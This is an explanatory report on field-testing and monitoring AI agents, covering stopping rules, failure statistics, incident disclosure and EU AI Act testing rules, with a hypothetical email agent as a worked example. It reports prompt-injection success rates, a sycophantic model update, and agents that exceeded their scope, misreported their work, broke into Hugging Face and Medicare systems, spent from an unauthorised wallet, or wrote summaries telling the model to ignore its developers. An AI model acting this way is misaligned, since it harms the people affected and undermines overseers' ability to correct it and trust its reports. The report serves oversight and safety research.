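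A single serious failure should pause the test until the makers understand the cause. Lesser failures need a numerical limit, because a few are almost certain. If the makers accept one lesser failure in 10,000 tasks, and volunteers give Pigeon 10,000 tasks a day, they should expect about one a day. They might pause the test on any day with five or more. If failures were independent, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 10% of month-long tests. If the true rate were five times the accepted one, the rule would have about an 80% chance of pausing the test within two days.

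The makers also need to decide when the test will end if all goes well. If they stop as soon as the results look good, they will probably overestimate how safe Pigeon is. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should have the authority to pause the test.

### What 300,000 tasks without a serious failure would show

A plan for Pigeon might have three stages:

| Stage | Volunteers | What Pigeon may do | Condition for going on |
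|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode for a week | 50 | Draft replies that nobody sends | No draft would have disclosed a secret |
| Approved sending for two weeks | 200 | Send what the user approves | Users catch at least 90% of planted mistakes |
| Delayed sending for 30 days | 1,000 | Send routine replies after 15 minutes | No serious failure, and lesser ones within the limit |

The small early stages protect people from common faults. If a flaw affected one user in 20, there would be a 92% chance of it affecting at least one of the first 50 volunteers.

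In the last stage, 1,000 people each giving Pigeon ten tasks a day for 30 days would produce 300,000 tasks. If none ended in a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate would be one in 100,000, by the rule of three. At 10 million tasks a day after general release, a rate that low could still mean 100 serious failures a day.

The real uncertainty is larger, because tasks from the same person are not independent. One volunteer's 300 tasks all involve the same mailbox, contacts and habits. If Pigeon can handle somebody's first 50 messages, it can probably handle the next 50, so these add less information than 50 messages from a stranger. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this:

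effective number of tasks = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of tasks, m is the number per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.05, the 300,000 tasks would provide as much information as about 19,000 independent ones. The upper bound would rise to roughly one in 6,300, or 1,600 failures a day. These figures are rough because the makers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. They could try several plausible values, perhaps based on less serious mistakes.

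Recruiting more people for less time would help. With the same ρ, 10,000 volunteers who each used Pigeon for three days would provide the equivalent of about 122,000 independent tasks. But a three-day test would miss problems that appear only after weeks, such as a summary that gradually loses the user's instructions. The makers could ask most volunteers to take part for a few days and a smaller group for several months.

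Some failures depend entirely on a person's set-up. If one user in 1,000 has an unusual mailbox that makes Pigeon leak messages, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 volunteers has such a mailbox. Giving the same volunteers more tasks wouldn't reduce that chance. Among 10 million customers, about 10,000 would have such a mailbox.

### Attacks during a pilot

A month without incidents can be particularly misleading about the risk from attackers, as a pilot by Anthropic helps to show. In August 2025, Anthropic offered 1,000 Max plan subscribers Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude click and type on websites. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company asked for volunteers without sensitive or safety-critical set-ups. Claude could not use financial sites and had to ask before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions.

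Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 prompt-injection test cases, with Claude in a mode where it could act without most approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The software developer Simon Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". A user's risk also depends on how often their agent meets an attack. If one web page in 100,000 contained an attack and each user's agent read 100 pages a day, an 11.2% success rate would mean about three successful attacks a month among 1,000 users, but more than 1,000 a day among 10 million. Attackers also have more reason to target an agent once millions of people use it, so the share of hostile pages could rise after release.

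Anthropic widened access as its test results improved. In November 2025, it opened the Claude in Chrome extension to all Max subscribers. An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment then succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic said even 1% was a meaningful risk. On 18 December, it extended the beta to all paid plans (*Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, 2025). Its safety guide later reported a rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in internal tests.

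A low attack success rate on an old test can be misleading. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original evaluation succeeded against its newer models, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks by professional red-teamers. On the new evaluation, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time, about 12 times the rate published when those safeguards were new. The tests differ in several ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show how much the result depends on the attacks. With the newest safeguards, the rate was 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

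All these figures come from staged attacks. Anthropic's posts don't report how often the 1,000 pilot users encountered a real attack, or how often Claude made ordinary mistakes in their browsers. The company adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to the library it uses for training, so wider use has probably made the product safer, but outsiders can't tell how much the pilot contributed.

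### Testing again after an update

Anthropic's general release also differed from the pilot version. By default, a classifier now approves actions that it judges safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that Claude still asks before costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases, and that Max and Team subscribers got the new panel before Pro subscribers. This order was sensible because months of experience with people approving actions is little evidence of how well a classifier does it.

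If Pigeon's makers changed the model on day 20 of their 30-day test, only the last 100,000 tasks would test the new version. If none of those tasks led to a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures would be about one in 33,000, and higher after allowing for repeated tasks from the same people. The makers should avoid large updates during the test, or give the update to a random half of the volunteers and compare the two groups.

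Repeating the whole test after every small correction would discourage repairs. Laboratory tests are probably enough for a new button or a corrected translation. But Pigeon should go back to a smaller group of users first if it gets a new model, a new permission or a change in how it remembers instructions.

### A bad update that users liked

A field test can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives an unusually frank account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

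OpenAI's laboratory tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

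The A/B test had real users and a comparison group, but it couldn't settle the question because people often enjoy flattery. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. A better measure would have been how often the model agreed with a user who was plainly mistaken, or encouraged a plan that a sensible friend would question. The training had a similar weakness because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

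OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limited the harm, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of them for a week, the complaints would probably still have appeared, and at most about five million people would have received it.

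OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to give direct feedback. This should bring in more opinions, but enthusiasts who sign up may be especially forgiving of early versions.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

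In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite decision and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task, and the other tested whether it told the user accurately what it had done.

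*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", or giving up too easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. A developer that measured only completed tasks might have counted the change as an improvement.

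An agent that oversteps is especially dangerous if it also doesn't admit what it did, because the user may not know that anything needs correcting. OpenAI found these failures without a public trial, and bad laboratory results can be reason enough to keep an agent out of people's accounts.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but not how OpenAI reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not be responsible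 for such decisions.

Later events support the case for publishing a pass mark in advance. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes the similar scores harder to interpret. The decline in honest reporting may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1's. If OpenAI had published a pass mark beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

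### How dots reached cheaper subscriptions

The day after news of the cancellation, OpenAI launched dots, which ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Pro and Business Premium subscribers received them first. Enterprise, education and healthcare customers could try a beta version if their administrators enabled it. About nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

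Some of the limits would suit a field test. When a dot does background research that nobody asked for, it can use only read-only tools, so it can't send messages or change anything in connected apps. It needs the user's approval to make purchases and must leave password changes to the user.

But the order of access followed price more closely than risk. Someone who pays for an expensive plan may have more experience with AI than a typical Plus subscriber, and may be better able to afford a mistaken purchase. Healthcare organisations, which hold some of the most sensitive data, could join from the start. Requiring an administrator's consent offers some protection, but administrators need evidence to decide whether to give it.

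OpenAI could have learned a lot from nine weeks of use by paying customers. At launch, it could have announced that Plus subscribers would get access only once, for example, fewer than one user in 10,000 a week reported an unauthorised action. The efficiency gains it cited in December could not replace such a condition.

OpenAI shared a success from early testing, in which a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved. This illustrates well what the product can do. To judge how dependable it is, a customer would also need to know how many dots prepared an invoice for the wrong amount.

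### People outside the test

A field test often affects more outsiders than volunteers. If each of Pigeon's 1,000 volunteers wrote to 30 different people during the month, the test would involve up to 30,000 outsiders who had not agreed to it. Besides labelling Pigeon's messages, the makers could ask a sample of recipients whether anything went wrong, since a volunteer may never hear that a message confused or upset somebody. The test should also have a separate stopping rule for harm to outsiders.

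Even a laboratory test can harm outsiders if its boundaries fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

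These tests had become field tests by accident, with none of the usual protections. The owners of the systems had not volunteered, and there was no agreement with them on how to stop the test or repair the damage. The models also seemed to believe they were in a simulation, which made them more dangerous because they treated real targets as if nothing were at stake. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on telling a model that a test is harmless. They should block outside connections with controls that the model can't change, check those controls before each test and have someone ready to contact anyone the test affects.

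Small tests can also miss problems for outsiders that arise when agents interact with one another. Baronchelli points out that testing each agent alone can't always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can matter. A volunteer's message would almost never reach another Pigeon during the test, but about one in ten would if a tenth of email users later adopted it. Two Pigeons might then exchange thank-you emails all night, or agree on a meeting that neither owner wanted. The makers could look for such problems by recruiting a few whole offices as well as scattered individuals.

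### The principle of validated deployment

An international group of researchers, companies and officials has agreed on some of these ideas. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle, "validated deployment", is that the tests and conditions for release should depend on how much an agent does alone, how sensitive its surroundings are and what it can do. Under this principle, developers should build the tests, the organisations that use an agent should decide when to widen or restrict its autonomy, and outside evaluators should check independently that it meets the conditions.

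Pigeon's plan fits this principle well. Pigeon's makers widen its autonomy in steps, restrict its subjects and test it again after major updates. Under the principle, validation likewise continues throughout an agent's use, with criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing the agent.

But the principle leaves most of the experiment's design open. It doesn't specify how many people should take part, how much they should differ from the staff, whether there should be a comparison group or how many failures should stop the test. Outside evaluators are supposed to use dynamic, realistic environments, but these could be simulations, so a developer could follow the principle quite closely without learning how real customers use the agent. This flexibility is reasonable in a principle that covers everything from a calendar assistant to a bank's loan system, but each industry would need to add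 its own numbers.

In other respects, Pigeon's makers have planned less than the principle requires. They would have to let an outside evaluator check their results, which would address part of Jackson's objection to companies judging their own products. The companion report also describes systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security problem. Similarly, if a user cancelled two of Pigeon's messages in a day, it could go back to asking that user before sending each message until they chose to trust it again.

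## What should developers monitor after release, and whom should they tell?

Pigeon could complete 300,000 tasks in its field test without a serious failure and still fail seriously 100 times a day once it is generally available. Its makers would have to find those failures in the records of ordinary use, which are also the only way to check a forecast made before release. Some of the people harmed would never learn that an agent was involved unless the makers told them.

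### What to record

The makers need to count tasks as well as failures, or they can't calculate a failure rate. They should split both counts by version, permission and type of account, because a low overall rate can include a much higher rate for some tasks. If Pigeon failed in one of every 10,000 tasks, all the failures could be in the 1% of tasks that involve shared mailboxes, where the rate would be one in 100.

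| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | The rate of each kind of failure | A one-line reply and a day's work may each count as one task |
| Actions taken | Harm that the agent's final report leaves out | An action can look normal and still be wrong for that user |
| Approvals requested, given and skipped | Actions the agent took without asking | A user who approves everything leaves a perfect record |
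| Reversals | Mistakes that users noticed | People also change their minds |
| Complaints | Harm that no software can detect | Most people never complain |
| Near misses | Faults that a safeguard or luck stopped in time | A better safeguard produces more of them |

As in the field test, the makers also need to record how Pigeon produced each message. Huo and colleagues describe a full record as containing, for each step, the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what came back. An agent can carry on after a bad decision and produce a wrong answer many steps later, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails. The record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure, so the makers also need a standard, searchable format.

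In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to identify six things developers might monitor: whether a system works, whether the service stays available, how people use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law and how it affects society. They found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, so Pigeon's makers would have to set most of their own. How people use AI systems came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

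### One failure, from log entry to retest

Suppose Pigeon is on general release, handles 10 million tasks a day and sends routine replies after a 15-minute delay. On Monday, its makers give version 4.2 to 5% of users. That morning, one of these users asks Pigeon to tell Sam about a change to a school trip. The log shows that a contact search returned two Sams, that Pigeon chose the first, and that the user cancelled the message seven minutes later and sent it to the other Sam. Nobody complained or was harmed.

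**Alert.** The makers count every message that a user cancels and then sends to somebody else, since a single cancelled message proves nothing. This normally happens once in 5,000 tasks, so they expect about 100 cases among the 500,000 tasks on the new version. By the end of Monday there are 300. The rate among people still using version 4.1 hasn't changed, which points to the update. The count also excludes wrong addresses that users didn't catch in time. If users catch only a quarter of them, another 900 messages reached the wrong person that day.

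The engineer on duty makes version 4.2 ask for approval whenever a name matches more than one contact. She does this before finding the cause, because the restriction is easy to impose and lift.

Her colleagues read 50 of the logs, with the users' permission, and found that the update had shortened the contact details the model receives. The model could no longer identify which Sam the user had written to most recently, so they restored the missing details.

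To retest the agent, the team replays the 300 cases in the laboratory, along with new ones. It then lifts the restriction for 1% of users. Their 100,000 tasks a day should produce about 20 cancellations if the repair has worked and 60 if it hasn't, so one day is enough to tell whether it has.

The makers need the version number in the log to do any of this. With it, they can also find every message that version 4.2 sent to one of several people with the same name, and warn the users for whom it sent them.

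### What field data show about agents

Developers have published little data of this kind. One of the most detailed studies, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

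New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more chances to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether people caught the mistakes that mattered.

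The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Their length rose smoothly across model releases, so growing trust and changes to the product probably explain part of the increase, which no test of the model alone could have predicted.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But if each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 27% of tasks with 40 calls would include at least one irreversible call. The true share may be lower, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

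Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers couldn't link customers' tool calls into sessions or tell real actions from simulated ones, and that many of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so actual involvement was probably lower. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The most important limit is that the study measured how much freedom people gave agents and what the agents did with it, not how often they caused harm. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to see whether those without coding experience could direct an agent, but that study was also about programming.

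OpenAI has looked more directly for misbehaviour by its own staff's coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, its monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, along with cases they had not reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so this comparison mainly covers the easier cases. OpenAI's monitor did much worse on the harder test in the GPT-5.5 card, which simulated unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

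### Why failures stay hidden

**Privacy.** The log needed to explain the mistake with the two Sams also contains the names of a user's friends. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activity can identify its user. Pigeon's makers could keep simple counts for everyone and full records for a short time, and let staff open a record only after an alert or a complaint. Reporting only on large groups protects people better but hides rare events. Anthropic's system left out any type of task that too few customers performed, so it may have missed some of the strangest failures.

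Developers can find some failures that users don't notice by looking at how people react. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

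This method suits chats, where people respond to every message. An agent that works overnight gets no reactions until morning, and a user who doesn't know that the agent skipped an invoice has no reason to be upset. Surveys don't solve the problem, because people ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy, as one participant told Rao and colleagues. Pigeon's makers would do better to pay people to check a random sample of finished tasks, with the users' consent. These checks wouldn't depend on users noticing problems, though even if a thousand checks in a week found no errors, the error rate could still be 0.3%.

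**Graders that make mistakes.** Nobody can read 10 million records a day, so developers use AI models to grade them. Suppose one task in 10,000 fails seriously, and a grader catches 95% of those failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. It would produce 950 correct alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones. If each alert took five minutes to review, developers would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. A second, slower grader could remove most of the false alerts, though it might also dismiss some correct ones.

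Graders can fail in worse ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. On 6 October, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Better models help, since Sheahan found that GPT-5 was a more accurate judge than OpenAI's older reasoning models. But a developer should still have people regularly check cases that the grader passed.

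**Data held by other companies.** If an insurer builds a claims agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI may see a request to the model but not the letter the insurer sends or the complaint that follows. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent either company from sharing its logs. A contract could require the insurer to report the number of tasks, reversals and serious failures to OpenAI without disclosing the contents of any claim.

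Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer, where nobody monitors it centrally. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. The services that agents use can do some of this monitoring. For example, an email provider can detect the sudden deletion of thousands of emails, and a bank can detect an odd series of payments, whichever model is responsible.

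### OpenAI's published incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour, which listed 19 by 16 October. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June, and that months passed before OpenAI found them and made them public. On 26 June, one model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

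Many of these agents were in training or testing, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a finished product misbehaves, but they are more useful as evidence about monitoring. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which suggests that some of that traffic had not been monitored. A check on finished work could also have missed some cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model whose summaries of its own earlier work included instructions to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

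On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards.

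Earlier that month, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had given OpenAI a reason to act by reporting that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The case is hard to handle under any reporting rule based on harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that posts on a dormant wiki don't fit neatly into the European categories of serious incident, and that reports under those rules go to authorities, not the public.

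### The Medicare breach

The people responsible for an Australian government website waited much longer than six business days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

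OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard of it nine days after the email.

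OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and the news then took nine days to reach the top of the government. A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident could have shortened only the second of these delays. Shortening the others would have required better monitoring and better procedures within the Australian government, respectively. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers companies' reporting obligations and the government's escalation procedures.

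The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to its use of a public mailbox (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. But the same weakness would have let anyone run commands on the server without a password. Services Australia needed to know that in August, even if OpenAI had not finished its investigation.

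### Who needs to know, and how soon

OpenAI's slower track makes sense for publication, because a public report can expose a weakness that the victim hasn't repaired. It would make no sense for private warnings. The law sets some deadlines, but a developer could adopt a stricter timetable of its own:

| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people and organisations | What happened to their data, money or systems, and how to limit the damage | Within a day of the developer identifying them |
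| Users | Which task or permission is unsafe, and what the developer has switched off | When the restriction takes effect |
| Regulators | The likely number of cases, the evidence and the planned repair | A first report within days, and a full one after the investigation |
| Other developers | How the failure arose, without customers' details | As soon as their products might share the flaw |
| The public | What happened, how often and what has changed | After the repair, or on a fixed date if it takes too long |

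A warning has to reach someone who can act on it. A developer that has broken into a government system should call the agency's security team and the national cybersecurity centre, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. Pigeon's 900 misaddressed messages are harder to deal with. Its developers can warn the senders and ask the recipients to delete the messages, but the sender may be the only person who knows whose secret a message contained.

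### The case against publishing everything

Security is the strongest reason to delay disclosure. If OpenAI had published its email to Services Australia the day it sent it, attackers could have had five days to use the method before the agency confirmed the problem. As with flaws found in testing, this risk justifies withholding the method for a while, but not hiding that an incident occurred.

False alarms are another problem. If most alerts are wrong, publishing every one would make the real failures hard to find and might frighten a bank's customers over a breach that never happened. The developer should publish confirmed cases individually and give only a total for the rest.

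Like published test scores, published incidents can make a careful developer look worse than a secretive one. Suppose two companies' agents each cause 100 serious failures. One company finds and publishes 60, and the other only five. The careful company would look 12 times as dangerous. Public databases don't correct this, because they often depend on the press. For example, the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is AI-generated from news coverage. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents at all.

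Aviation faced a similar problem. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe their mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details, warns those who can fix urgent hazards and publishes the lessons. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

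An independent body could do the same for agents. If Pigeon's makers reported the mistake with the two Sams, other developers could check their own contact searches, and the public would not need to know which company was involved. The body could also withhold details that would help attackers, and employees could report problems to it as well as to their own company's senior leaders.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because there are few large developers and a description of an unusual agent might identify its maker. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The FAA's waiver protects individuals, and extending it to companies could let a developer escape responsibility by filing a report. It would be safer to protect employees who report in good faith, and companies only for near misses whose causes they promptly fix. The Medicare breach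 would not have qualified, just as an air accident doesn't qualify for the FAA's waiver.

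## What does the law require?

Laws written for AI cover few of the failures described so far. The European Union's AI Act applies its detailed duties only to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while new laws in California, New York and Illinois concern the largest models and the worst disasters. An agent that emails the wrong person is usually covered by neither. Older laws on advertising, data protection and defective products cover more, and the EU's product liability rules will expand to include software on 9 December 2026.

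### Testing high-risk systems on real people

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 60 and 61 set out how a company may carry out such tests on high-risk systems. The full text, with this year's changes marked, is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Among other things, the company must:

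- send a test plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned and obtain its approval;
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, or within 12 if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer;
- obtain informed consent from the people taking part, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data;
- have qualified people oversee the test;
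- make sure that people can reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. It is also liable under ordinary law for any damage.

These rules resemble the plan for Pigeon's field test, but they are stricter in one respect because they require approval. However, if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. An overworked regulator could therefore let a badly designed test go ahead by default. Outsiders can't easily check the design, because only the authorities and the European Commission can see the registered details unless the company agrees to publish them.

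The reversibility rule suits a system that scores loan applications better than an agent that takes actions. A bank can ignore a bad score, but nobody can retract a confidential email once a stranger has read it. An agent's developer could comply more convincingly by delaying each action, as Pigeon's makers planned to do, than by promising to undo it later.

Consent has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Recital 141* lists informed consent among the guarantees that make up for the possible effects of testing on individuals. But the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* limits test subjects to people who "participate" in the test. Pigeon's 1,000 volunteers would clearly count as participants, but it is much less clear that the 30,000 people they write to would, so the company might not need the recipients' consent.

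### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, made real-world testing available for more kinds of system. Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. It now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests in sectors with their own safety rules, such as cars and aviation.

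The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, these now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. The technical standards were not ready in time, and many countries were late in setting up their authorities.

Articles 60 and 61 have not been postponed, and Digital Policy Alert lists the extended testing framework as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines a high-risk system has been postponed, so it is unclear whether a company testing a hiring agent today has to follow the testing rules. A cautious company would follow them, because a test that meets the conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market.

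A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is also exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A rarely updated product could stay exempt for years. An agent that gets a new model every few months might lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators regard as a significant change.

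### Whether a personal agent is high-risk

An ordinary personal agent is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, policing and the courts, and sorting email and buying groceries are not among them. Pigeon's makers could therefore run their whole field test in the EU without approval under Article 60, though data protection law would still apply.

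Under the Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is defined partly by the company's advertising. If Pigeon's makers advertised it for filtering job applications, it would be a high-risk system, even if the software were unchanged. How much a product can do on its own doesn't determine its classification. An agent with access to someone's bank account, medical letters and front-door lock may fall outside the high-risk rules, while a much simpler program that ranks job applicants falls within them.

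Suppose instead that a shop owner starts using the ordinary Pigeon to choose between applicants. Under Article 25, the owner becomes the "provider", the party with most of the legal duties. The Omnibus also requires the original maker to help, including by telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". But the maker is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in Pigeon's terms could therefore leave the shop owner without the information needed to fulfil a provider's duties.

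The Omnibus also narrowed the other route into the high-risk category, which covers AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. AI used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger health or safety. A voice agent that controls a lift's doors is still high-risk, but one that only chooses the music is not.

### What developers must disclose

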